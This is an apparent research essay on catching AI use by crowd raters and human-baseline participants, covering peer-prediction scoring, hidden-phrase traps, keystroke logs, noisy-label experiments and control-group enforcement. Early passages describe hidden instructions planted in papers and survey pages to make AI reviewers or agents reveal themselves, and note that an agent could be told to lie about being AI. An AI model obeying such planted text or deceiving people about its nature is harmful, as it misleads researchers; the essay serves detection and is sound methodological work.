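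Another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, hid instructions in its 2026 papers that told AI models to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). An honest reviewer could easily write that phrase. Two rare phrases are much stronger evidence of AI use, and choosing them separately for each paper prevents reviewers from warning one another which words to delete.

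Sometimes people see the hidden text. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for NeurIPS, found the instructions when he converted a paper to a Word document. He assumed its authors were trying to manipulate reviewers and recommended rejection, then withdrew the recommendation when he found the same thing in a second paper. In a rating project, a rater might mark down an AI answer for containing strange instructions that the project had added. The project would also have to keep the hidden text out of its training data.

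People who use screen readers face a greater risk of being wrongly flagged. This software reads pages aloud for blind users, and it may read white text too. A blind rater who hears an instruction to write "hazelnut" could take it for an attention check and obey. Prolific warns of false positives for people who use assistive technology or dark mode, which changes the page's colours. A project could reduce the risk by addressing the instruction to language models and by asking flagged raters how they read the page before acting on the flag.

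Prolific also tells researchers that hidden text does not reliably distinguish people from AI, but the paper it cites is from 2020, before ChatGPT. More recently, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that two hidden instructions were among their five best tests. Fewer than 2% of in-person participants failed each one, compared with more than 40% of commercial AI agents with simple prompts. These results may not apply to raters who are blind, since a group of 211 people may include few or none. The method also misses anyone who copies only the two answers into a chatbot or sends it a screenshot, where white text on a white background is invisible.

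An open request for human-only answers can stop some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents through their survey. When the page included this request, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity finished seven of 30. Gemini refused every version of the survey. When Claude and Perplexity did complete a survey, they almost always admitted to being AI if asked. A person determined to cheat could instruct an agent to lie, as Westwood did with his, but an open request is easy to add and affects blind raters no differently from other raters.

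### Consent, and the cost of a wrong flag

Keystroke logs can contain text that raters never meant to submit, such as a deleted sentence or a private message pasted by mistake. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for a university research lab, recommends recording only patterns such as typing and pasting, not sensitive content. It also advises researchers to check that any use of IP addresses complies with EU data protection rules.

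Projects that record less of what raters do also catch less AI use. One participant in Xu and Malkin's study pasted text containing the phrase "Ask ChatGPT" and removed those words before submitting the answer, so Xu and Malkin found them only because they had saved what people pasted. Their consent form told participants that the survey would record what they typed, where they clicked and how they moved the mouse. It is harder to get consent for hidden instructions, because explaining them in detail defeats their purpose. A project can still tell raters in advance that it tests for AI use, without saying how.

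Researchers often act on weaker evidence than this. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. Only five of the 44 had used an automatic detector, while 28 mentioned an AI-like style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Speed is a doubtful clue, given that Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users were, if anything, slower. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.)

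Seventeen of the 44 rejected the work they suspected, and 17 blocked workers. Seven withheld payment, and 13 took no action. A rejected worker can lose access to later studies as well as the fee, because researchers often admit only people whose past work has a high approval rate. Xu and Malkin required more than 98%, so a worker with 100 submissions no longer qualifies after two rejections.

Repeated checks make wrong accusations more likely. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest explanations and each rater writes 100. If the errors are independent, a rule that removes raters after one flag would dismiss about 63% of honest raters, while a rule that requires five flags would dismiss about 0.3%. But the errors may not be independent. If a detector wrongly flags one person's plain English as AI writing, it will probably do so again, and a reviewer told to look for an overall pattern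 will then find one in an honest rater's work.

Xu and Malkin avoided much of this harm by paying everyone, whether or not they suspected AI use. Prolific likewise tells researchers that its suggested techniques can guide which answers they analyse, but are not alone grounds for rejecting a participant. A project can leave an explanation out of a dataset on fairly weak evidence, because it loses only one record. Before it refuses to pay a rater or removes them, it should have stronger evidence, such as a hidden-phrase match together with a paste record, and give them a chance to explain.

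## Detecting AI help when the answer is only a choice

A rater can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot on their phone which answer is better, and click that one. This leaves no text to classify or paste to log. Wang and colleagues' score can't be used either, because it is based on habits across several written answers. Yet just over half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer.

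A project can still compare raters' choices with one another and with a chatbot's. It can also ask raters to explain their choices and then check the explanations.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Peer prediction* is a family of methods for scoring answers when nobody knows the right ones. A rater gets a high score if their answers help predict another rater's. Researchers developed these methods to pay people for honest effort on tasks such as reviewing restaurants or grading other students' essays, but a project can also use the scores to look for bad raters.

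Counting agreements doesn't work, because if only 5% of comments in a dataset are toxic, two people who mark everything "not toxic" without reading will agree every time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a solution that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013. A rater gains a point for matching a peer's answer to the same question, and loses a point if their answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different question. The two people who never read gain and lose a point every time, so they score zero.

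For questions with two options, the average score is the pair's agreement rate minus the rate expected by chance, which is also the numerator of kappa. In one of Shnayder and colleagues' examples, two raters both give one answer 40% of the time, both give the other 30% of the time, and otherwise disagree. They agree on 70% of questions and would agree on 50.5% by chance, so their average score is 0.195. With more options, two different answers can also count as agreement if they occur together more often than expected by chance, as "slightly better" and "much better" might.

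Shnayder and colleagues mention Gao and colleagues' objection that raters may score better by coordinating on something other than their own judgement. Raters who ask the same chatbot coordinate in this way without meaning to. Later work has not solved the problem in general. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, proves results about participants who deceive alone and leaves collusion to further research.

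### Taking out the model's own answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the project ask a chatbot the same questions. It then groups the questions by the chatbot's answer and applies peer prediction within each group. For two-option questions, a pair's average score is

Σₖ P(Z = k) × [ P(same answer | Z = k) − P(same answer by chance | Z = k) ],

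where Z is the chatbot's answer and k runs over the possible answers. The chance term comes from how often each rater gives each answer within the group.

When the chatbot chose the left answer, two raters who copy it will nearly always choose left too. Their answers then match about as often on different comparisons as on the same one, so the score is close to zero. Careful raters sometimes choose right, and they tend to do so on the same comparisons, so their answers match more often on the same comparison than on different ones.

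In this invented example, each pair of raters judges 100 comparisons, and the chatbot picks left and right equally often:

| | Two careful raters | Two raters copying the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose the model's answer | 68 | 92 |
| Both chose the other answer | 16 | 0 |
| Chose differently from each other | 16 | 8 |
| Agreement | 84% | 92% |
| Ordinary peer prediction score | 0.34 | 0.42 |
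| Chance agreement, given the model's answer | 63.5% | 92.3% |
| Score given the model's answer | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The copiers disagree eight times because a chatbot doesn't always give the same answer twice. Ordinary peer prediction ranks the copiers above the careful raters, and the conditioned score reverses the order. The two careful raters reject the model's choice on the same 16 items, while chance alone would produce about six such cases.

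### What the method assumes

The project needs several raters per question, and both the questions and the raters must be similar enough to pool. Zhang and colleagues also give two guarantees.

The broader guarantee covers any way of cheating. It requires that, given the answer from the project's own chatbot, a copier's answer adds almost no information about the right answer or another copier's answer. The narrower guarantee covers what the paper calls *naive strategies*, in which a rater answers some questions honestly and copies a chatbot or guesses on the rest. It requires only that, after accounting for the chatbot's answer, two honest raters still have more in common than two copiers or a copier and an honest rater.

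The narrower guarantee doesn't cover a rater who forms an opinion and then combines it with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies complex and impractical, but some seem quite natural. For example, if a rater reads both answers and asks a chatbot only when torn between them, whether they copy depends on their own opinion. Such selective use would fit the brief ChatGPT exchanges that Sehgal and colleagues found.

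Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions on two sets of real ratings. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific had judged each of 10,461 comparisons of AI answers on a five-point scale. Five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered every question three times.

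The assumption behind the broader guarantee generally failed, because separate runs of the same model still shared information after the researchers accounted for a third run. The narrower assumption held except for GPT-4 on the preference data, where two runs shared more information than two people did (0.256 against 0.225 on the paper's measure). Two raters who both copied GPT-4 could therefore give each other better scores than two honest raters would.

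### How well it finds cheats

Nobody knew which of the real raters had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of raters copied a model on every question, up to another 20% answered at random, and up to 20% more gave the dataset's most common answer nine times out of ten.

The table shows the results for the preference data. Each figure is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen honest rater above a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

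| Model the cheats copied | Simple agreement | Ordinary peer prediction | Estimated error rates | Conditioned peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The "estimated error rates" column uses a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each rater's error rates until the estimates settle. It did as well as the new conditioned method or better against the four weaker models, probably because those models' choices looked like ordinary mistakes. It did badly against GPT-4. In its worst tenth of trials it scored 0.41 or less, which means it tended to rank cheats above honest raters. The conditioned method scored 0.77 or less in its worst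 tenth.

Raters now have much stronger chatbots than GPT-4, so the GPT-4 row is probably the best guide to current preference data. The method may have worked there, even though its assumption failed, because copiers were a minority and the score usually compared them with honest people. If most raters copied the same model, the copiers could score higher than the honest raters.

With a figure of 0.85, and assuming honest raters' and cheats' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of honest raters catches only about 43% of cheats. If one in ten raters cheats, about half of those flagged would be honest. The true accuracy could be somewhat better, since some of the real raters who scored badly may have been cheating too.

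The method costs fairly little to run. In most of the tests, it beat ordinary peer prediction after asking the model only half of the questions.

### Honest raters who agree with the model

The conditioned score has little to measure when people and models have similar preferences. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, people agreed with one another on nearly 80% of comparisons. They agreed with language models at rates from about 80% to 90.33%, and the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

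If honest raters match the model on a share p of two-way comparisons, they can score at most 2p(1 − p), even if they always agree with each other. At 76%, as in the invented example, the maximum is 0.36. It falls to 0.18 at 90% and to less than 0.10 at 95%, so a careful person who happens to judge as the model does looks much like a copier. An honest rater with unusual tastes also scores badly, because few other people share their disagreements with the model.

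This problem is worse for human baselines. On the science test GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-mini far outscored Xu and colleagues' participants. An expert who answered most questions correctly would match the model and look suspicious, while two people who shared a common misconception would score well under the method. Zhang and colleagues warn against using it where models clearly outperform people.

Copiers may also use different models. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score separately for each likely model and keeping the lowest. This worked well in a simulation where copiers chose between two models and the project had answers from both. But every extra model gives an honest rater another chance of a low score. The researchers also argue that copiers who each use a different model are easy to catch as outliers. This argument is less convincing if leading models agree as often as they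 did in *TaP*.

A more practical obstacle is that different raters must judge the same comparisons, and many projects collect only one judgement per comparison. Even when raters overlap, each needs many shared comparisons. With ten shared comparisons, chance alone would typically shift a careful rater's score in the example by almost 0.2, which is the whole gap between the careful raters and the copiers. With 100, the typical shift is about 0.06.

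A project without that much overlap could look for golden questions that experts agree on but popular chatbots get wrong. A rater who passes ordinary golden questions but repeatedly makes the chatbots' mistakes on these is probably copying. The project would have to retest the questions whenever new models came out.

None of these scores separates useful AI help from AI replacing the rater's judgment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) allowed people checking preference data to use search engines and chatbots, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a rater that one answer contains a false date, and the rater changes their choice. The label improves, but it also moves closer to the model's choice, so the rater's score may fall. Zhang and colleagues leave this distinction to future work.

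### Asking for a reason

Some projects require raters to explain their choices. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), people on Prolific compared 1,350 pairs of emails, messages and posts that AI models had drafted using private information. They marked whether each draft leaked something sensitive or left out something useful, chose the better one, and gave a reason. One rater preferred an email about food rations because the alternative revealed the recipients' medical details.

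Each person judged only six pairs, far too few for a reliable peer prediction score, so the researchers relied on the explanations instead. The website rejected explanations shorter than 12 words and warned people about likely mistakes, such as finishing in under 90 seconds or preferring the only draft they had marked as leaking.

Tamber and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, audit every explanation. It gave each one a quality score from 1 to 5 and looked for three kinds of problem:

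- an explanation that argues for the draft the rater rejected
- a claim that contradicts the boxes the rater ticked
- a detail that doesn't appear in the drafts or the story behind them

The researchers then reviewed raters with many flagged explanations by hand, and deleted all the work of those they judged to be poor.

This makes random clicking much harder, because a disengaged rater has to find a specific detail that supports whichever draft they clicked. The remaining raters agreed on 78.1% of preferences, but this may not be because of the audit. The researchers had kept only pairs for which at least two of their three AI judges preferred the same draft, so these comparisons were probably clearer than usual.

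The audit mostly moves the problem of detecting AI help from the rater's choice to the rater's explanation. None of its questions cover who wrote the explanation, and a chatbot can easily produce a specific, consistent one for its own verdict. Explanations get the top score when they spell out the trade-off between privacy and completeness, which chatbots do readily, so the audit may be more likely to flag an honest rater who writes tersely than one who copies from a chatbot. To catch the copying, the project would need to detect AI writing in passages that may be only a dozen words long, and text detectors are least reliable on passages that short.

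A rater can also copy an AI's choice and write the reason unaided. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not notice 91% of the time, and the reasons they gave were as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write. One participant praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

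The swap was hard to notice because the page showed only one answer, whereas raters in PrivacyAlign could see both. Some of Wu's participants may have noticed without objecting. But the experiment shows that people can write a plausible defence of a choice they didn't make, and a rater who has just selected the answer a chatbot chose could presumably do the same.

Tamber and colleagues' website also offered AI help after a rater had submitted their labels, choice and reason. It showed an AI-written list of the information in each draft, with no opinion on which was better, and let the rater revise their answers. A project that saves the answers from before and after this help can see what changed, but not whether the rater had already asked another chatbot.

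Written reasons also provide more information for conditioned scoring than a click does. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of their method on reviews of 500 scientific papers. They had GPT-4 turn each review into 19 scores for qualities such as novelty and clarity, removed the part that resembled a chatbot's review of the same paper, and compared what was left with other people's reviews. This detected simulated cheating better than comparing the full reviews did. A rating project could similarly check whether two raters mention the same flaw when a chatbot doesn't, but it would need longer explanations than a 12-word minimum is likely to produce.

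## Screening people who provide human baselines

Collecting more comparisons can make up for random choices in preference data, but a human baseline is an average score, so guessing lowers it however many people take the test. Disengaged participants therefore make the model look better by comparison. Participants who use AI pull the human score towards the model's, usually upwards, because models now outscore ordinary participants on many tests.

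### Two errors that can cancel out

Suppose honest people get 60% of a test's questions right, and people who ask a chatbot get 90% right. If 10% of participants use a chatbot, the measured score is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63%.

If 30% use one, the score is 69%. A model that scored 65% would beat honest people but lose to this sample.

Now add an equal share of people who guess among four options and get 25% right:

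| AI-assisted | Guessing | Measured score | Score after removing every guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 0% | 63% | 63% |
| 30% | 0% | 69% | 69% |
| 10% | 10% | 59.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 58.5% | 72.9% |

The two errors nearly cancel, so a plausible score doesn't show that the data are clean. A project that screened out all guessing but no AI use would make its baseline less accurate. In the last row, the baseline would go from within two points of the true score to almost 13 points too high.

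Real chatbot users may ask about only some questions or reject good advice. To measure how much AI help changes people's scores, Xu and colleagues took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed new participants the model's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each. People without these suggestions got 28.4% of the questions right, and people with them got 38.3%, close to the model's 37.7%. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

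### What recent baselines could have caught

Xu and colleagues' main baseline was better protected against disengaged people than against AI use. They recruited experienced fact-checkers, used attention checks and reviewed submissions by hand, which gave them a fair chance of catching someone who guessed throughout. But their rules allowed AI tools for finding information, so the published score reflects the performance of people with internet access and possibly some AI help, not people working alone.

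The time limit may also have made using a chatbot more tempting. Participants had an hour for up to 17 questions, and a red border appeared around the answer area once they had spent ten minutes on a question.

A few bad answers could decide the closest comparison in that study. The test used 60 conversations in which an AI assistant might have a hidden agenda. The majority vote of participants was right on 83.3% of them and GPT-5-mini on 81.7%, a difference of one conversation.

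Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, built a baseline for questions with no right answer. Seven crowdworkers judged each of 1,200 business dilemmas, such as whether to replace a product the customer had broken. Each worker chose whether to follow the company's rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior. The researchers mixed in dummy scenarios that told workers which action to select, and excluded everyone who failed them.

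Several dummy scenarios would catch most people who clicked at random but, like other attention checks, would probably miss those who used a chatbot.

Both kinds of bad rater could distort the study's comparison of people with models. When breaking the rule would bring the employee a bonus or promotion, people broke it in 20.1% of decisions, while three leading models did so in 0.6% to 4.0%. If 30% of the workers had copied a model that broke the rule 2% of the time, the rate among honest workers would have been about 28%. If 30% had clicked at random instead, it would have been about 14%. In both cases, honest workers would still have broken the rule more often than the models.

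Agreement between the workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11. Kawarada and colleagues take this as evidence that the dilemmas were genuine. They may be right, but random clicking also lowers agreement. Repeating some dilemmas would help separate the two explanations.

For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google wrote elementary questions that AI models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each of 315 questions. They could use pen and paper or a blank scratchpad, but not chatbots, web search, calculators, or copy and paste. The team logged how long people took, and a reviewer separated the participants' mistakes from faults in the questions.

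Logged times can reveal someone who answers instantly, but the typical answer took 1.5 minutes, which is long enough to ask a chatbot. When describing the baseline, Kelly and colleagues list the prohibited tools but don't mention supervision or screen recording.

People got 80.3% of the answers right. The team then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved. After further checks, 136 questions remained, on which the same people had scored 90.8%. The published counts imply that the score was already 90.8% after the first cut, so the whole rise came from selecting questions that these people had answered well. Some of those answers were probably lucky, so a new group would probably score below 90.8%. Even if all 315 questions had been equally hard, the rule would have raised the score to about 88%.

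The five best models averaged 96% to 98% on single attempts at the finished test. Someone who secretly used one would therefore probably raise the human score, even though the test was built around chatbots' mistakes.

In one part of *HumanVQA*, which tested people on questions about images, a timing check identified a participant with a median reaction time of 0.1 seconds, while everyone else's was between 1.8 and 8.6 seconds. This person got 30% right, where guessing would give about 25%, and the researchers excluded them. In the main online study, the researchers kept all 100 participants, of whom 84 passed all eight attention checks, 11 failed one and five failed two.

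The design also made it difficult for people to get help from AI. In half of the trials, the image disappeared after 80 milliseconds, which left almost no time to photograph it. In the other half, people could view the image for as long as they liked but typically moved on within three seconds. This design would work for few other baselines, because most test questions take much longer to read.

### What to report about a baseline

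*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes a checklist for human baselines. Developers should state:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's
- the testing conditions, including the resources people could use

A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another comparison, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three developers' models from spring 2025 with the whole standard, not just the part on baselines. All three developers' reports included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

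Reports often give a human baseline without even saying how many people took part. In the audit of 101 image benchmarks described in *HumanVQA*, 28 reports did this.

Testing conditions can affect human baselines as much as cheating does. In HumanVQA's experiment, people got 66.9% of questions right when they glimpsed the image before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. That 14-point difference is larger than the nine points that 30% AI use added in the earlier example. Thirteen of 20 models beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

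To judge the screening, readers would need to know the rule on AI use, how the researchers enforced it, and how many people each check removed.

### Keeping a control group away from chatbots

Researchers who run randomised trials of AI help have to enforce a ban on chatbots, because they compare people who have AI with a control group that doesn't. If a share c of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group, then

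measured benefit = (1 − c) × true benefit.

With 10% cheating, a true benefit of 20 points would look like 18, so cheating in a trial of dangerous skills makes AI look safer than it is.

A laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had the strictest controls. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The researchers supplied laptops and smartphones, and blocked chatbots on both the devices and the network for the 76 people in the control group. They also blocked email and messaging, and let people read online forums but not post. The rules prohibited studying the tasks at home, where those blocks didn't apply.

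In an exit survey, four of the 76 participants said they had used AI for help in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Hong and colleagues kept these four in the main analysis, then repeated it without them and reached the same conclusions. Keeping them preserves the random assignment, while removing them could introduce a new bias because people who break the rule may be more determined than the others or struggling more.

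Only five people in the control group and four of the 77 in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, so the four admitted users could have affected the comparison. If all four had been among the five who succeeded in the control group, removing them would have left one success in 72. Even then, the difference from the AI group could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.2).

Some control participants who used AI probably didn't admit it. In the 2023 crowdwork experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, only about a third of the people who almost certainly used a chatbot admitted it. At that rate, about 11 of the 76 control participants would have used AI. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, a difference of 13.5 points. Correcting for 11 users would raise the difference to about 16 points, or probably less if they used AI only occasionally.

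Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had less control over which tools participants used. Their 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some for up to 13 hours. The control condition allowed web searches but not chatbots or Google's AI summaries. The study's platform logged every request to the AI models it hosted, but couldn't log requests to participants' personal ChatGPT accounts.

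The researchers acknowledge this gap. They argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were in-person staff paid by the hour with no reward for good results. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't measure compliance.

The low control score is some evidence that most control answers were produced without AI. People got about 5% of answers right without AI and just over 17% with it. If any AI help in the control group was equally accurate, it could have produced at most about 30% of the control answers, even if honest work produced no right answers. The true share is probably much lower, since honest people must have got some right.

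A ban on chatbots also doesn't stop people from finding the answers elsewhere. A few participants discovered that questions from two of the public tests were online in full. Zhang, Knight and colleagues stopped collecting data early for one of these tests and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

Screen recordings can reveal unauthorised help when people work remotely. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a trial in which university students learned Python or game theory with or without a chatbot. The researchers required recordings to check for such help. A recording shows a chatbot in another window even if the student retypes its answer, but it doesn't show a phone beside the computer.

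A ban is easier to enforce during an exam than throughout a course. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trial with high school students in Taipei, students learned Python on an AI tutoring platform and then took the final exam at school without digital devices. This works well for measuring what someone has learned, but it would not suit a baseline in which people need to search the web or write software for several hours.

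Skilled people may also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked experienced software developers to list their upcoming tasks, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

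METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR concluded that the study gave only very weak evidence of how much AI now speeds up developers. Monitoring can't fix this, because the people and tasks are missing before the work begins. A baseline of skilled testers working without AI could have the same problem if the people who rely on AI most decline to take part. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

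### Supervision, sample size and pay

Supervised tests usually involve fewer and less varied people. Hong and colleagues recruited around Boston, and 81% of their participants were undergraduates. *HumanVQA* had 100 online participants in its main study but only 20 in person.

Whether the smaller sample is worth it depends on how many people would cheat online. Return to the test on which honest people average 60% and chatbot users 90%, and suppose individual scores typically vary by 15 points. With 20 supervised people, the average would typically be off by about 3.4 points through chance alone. With 400 people online, chance adds less than one point, but AI use adds a bias:

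| AI-assisted share online | Typical error, 400 people online | Typical error, 20 supervised people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 10% | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 30% | 9.0 points | 3.4 points |

The online test is clearly better at the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found across Prolific, but the supervised test is better at the 30% rate found for summarising a medical abstract. This comparison assumes that the supervised people resemble the population of interest, which may not be true of a room of students.

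A project could give everyone the online test and supervise a random sample of them. A higher average score in the unsupervised group would suggest AI use, but the supervised group would have to be fairly large. With 20 supervised people, the gap would have to be about seven points to stand out from chance, which would mean that nearly a quarter of the unsupervised group had used a chatbot. With 100, a gap of just over three points would be enough, which would mean that about 11% had used one.

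Bonuses for accuracy create another conflict. Suppose a test has 18 questions with four options each and pays 50p per right answer. On average, a random guesser would earn £2.25, an honest worker £5.40 and a chatbot user £8.10. The bonus encourages guessers to try, but it also encourages honest workers to use a chatbot, which would probably take less effort.

There is little direct evidence on how much accuracy bonuses lead people to use AI. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in better-paid studies, but those studies were also longer and may have involved harder work. Until someone tests this directly, it is probably safer to pay people working unsupervised at home by the hour, and to offer accuracy bonuses only where someone can watch for AI use.

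In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) avoid collecting new human baselines, citing cost and the contamination of crowdsourced answers by AI. They instead test whether a model identifies the same moral issues in a story after they add irrelevant details to it.

One of the contamination figures the paper cites is too high. It says AI supplied up to 45% of survey submissions in the study by Rilla and colleagues, but that figure was the share of people who copied or pasted anything during a pilot. The paper's method also relies on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the plain stories, so any errors in those baselines would carry over.

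## What removing flagged raters does to the data

Many projects delete a flagged rater's answers. This improves the data only if keeping the answers would do more harm than deleting them. The harm from keeping them depends on whether the rater was clicking at random or copying a chatbot.

### Random votes and copied votes

Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B, but a share c of the project's raters don't use their own judgement. If those raters pick A with probability q, A's share of all votes is

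(1 − c) × 80% + c × q.

For random clickers, q is 50%. For people who copy a chatbot that always makes the same choice, q is either 0% or 100%.

Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, a reward model fitted to these votes learns a score gap between A and B equal to the log odds, ln(A's share / B's share). Each 0.69 added to the gap doubles the odds in A's favour. The table shows the results when a fifth of raters are bad.

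| What the other fifth of raters do | Votes for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judge attentively, like everyone else | 80% | 1.39 |
| Click at random | 74% | 1.05 |
| Copy a model that always picks B | 64% | 0.58 |
| Copy a model that always picks A | 84% | 1.66 |

Random clicking only weakens the measured preference, but copying a model's answers shifts it towards the model's choice and can reverse it if enough raters do it. If 80% of attentive raters prefer A and the model picks B, B overtakes A once more than 37.5% of all raters copy the model. If only 55% prefer A, just over 9% is enough. Close comparisons are therefore the easiest to reverse, and probably also the ones where raters are most tempted to ask a model for help.

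A screen that catches only random clickers can make the result slightly worse. Suppose a project has 60 attentive raters, 20 random clickers who split evenly between A and B, and 20 people who copy a model that picks B. If 60% of the attentive raters choose A, it gets 46 of the 100 votes, so B leads by mistake. If an attention check then removes all the clickers, A gets 36 of the remaining 80 votes, or 45%, and B's lead grows.

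### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers measure this kind of damage by reversing some labels in an existing dataset and training a model on the result. The share of reversed labels differs from the share of bad raters. When a comparison has a clear answer, a rater who clicks at random gets it wrong only half the time, so if 20% of raters click at random, they make about 10% of the labels wrong.

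In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested error rates of up to 50% on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a chat assistant. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the trained model gave a better answer than before this training.

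When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%. Eighty percent of raters would have to click at random to make 40% of labels wrong, so a few random clickers are unlikely to ruin a dataset.

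Newer experiments also show that random errors reduce accuracy gradually. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three preference datasets after reversing some labels at random. Average accuracy (guessing would give 50%) fell from 72.6% with the original labels to 67.8% when a fifth were reversed and 62.8% when two-fifths were.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the errors depend on the content instead. They calculated an error probability for each pair from features such as answer length, then reversed the pairs with the highest probabilities. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, a small model trained with DPO. Accuracy is how often the model favours the right answer in a pair.

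| Labels reversed | Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Accuracy, HH_Golden | Win rate, HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On HH_Golden, where the better answer is usually easy to recognise, reversing 10% of labels cut the win rate by 53 points but accuracy by only five. On UltraFeedback, with 40% of labels reversed, the win rate was nearly back to normal although accuracy was close to guessing. A developer who tracked only one of these measures could miss serious damage. The drop in win rate on HH_Golden is far worse than anything Gao and colleagues saw at 10%, which suggests that patterned errors can do more harm than random ones, although the models and datasets also differed.

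Labels copied from a chatbot are more like these patterned errors. Suppose a chatbot disagrees with most people on a fifth of pairs. If a fifth of raters copy it, about 4% of the labels will be wrong, less than half as many as if those raters had clicked at random. But all of those errors will favour the chatbot's choices. None of the three experiments used wrong labels from people who had copied a chatbot, and the lowest error rate that Xu, Ye and colleagues tested was 10%.

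*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. Zhang, Jing and colleagues cite an estimate of 20–30% for the same dataset. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so random clicking alone would explain even the 20% figure only if 40% of the raters did it. Much of the supposed error is probably honest disagreement, since Ouyang and colleagues' screened contractors also disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons.

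### When raters see a model's answer

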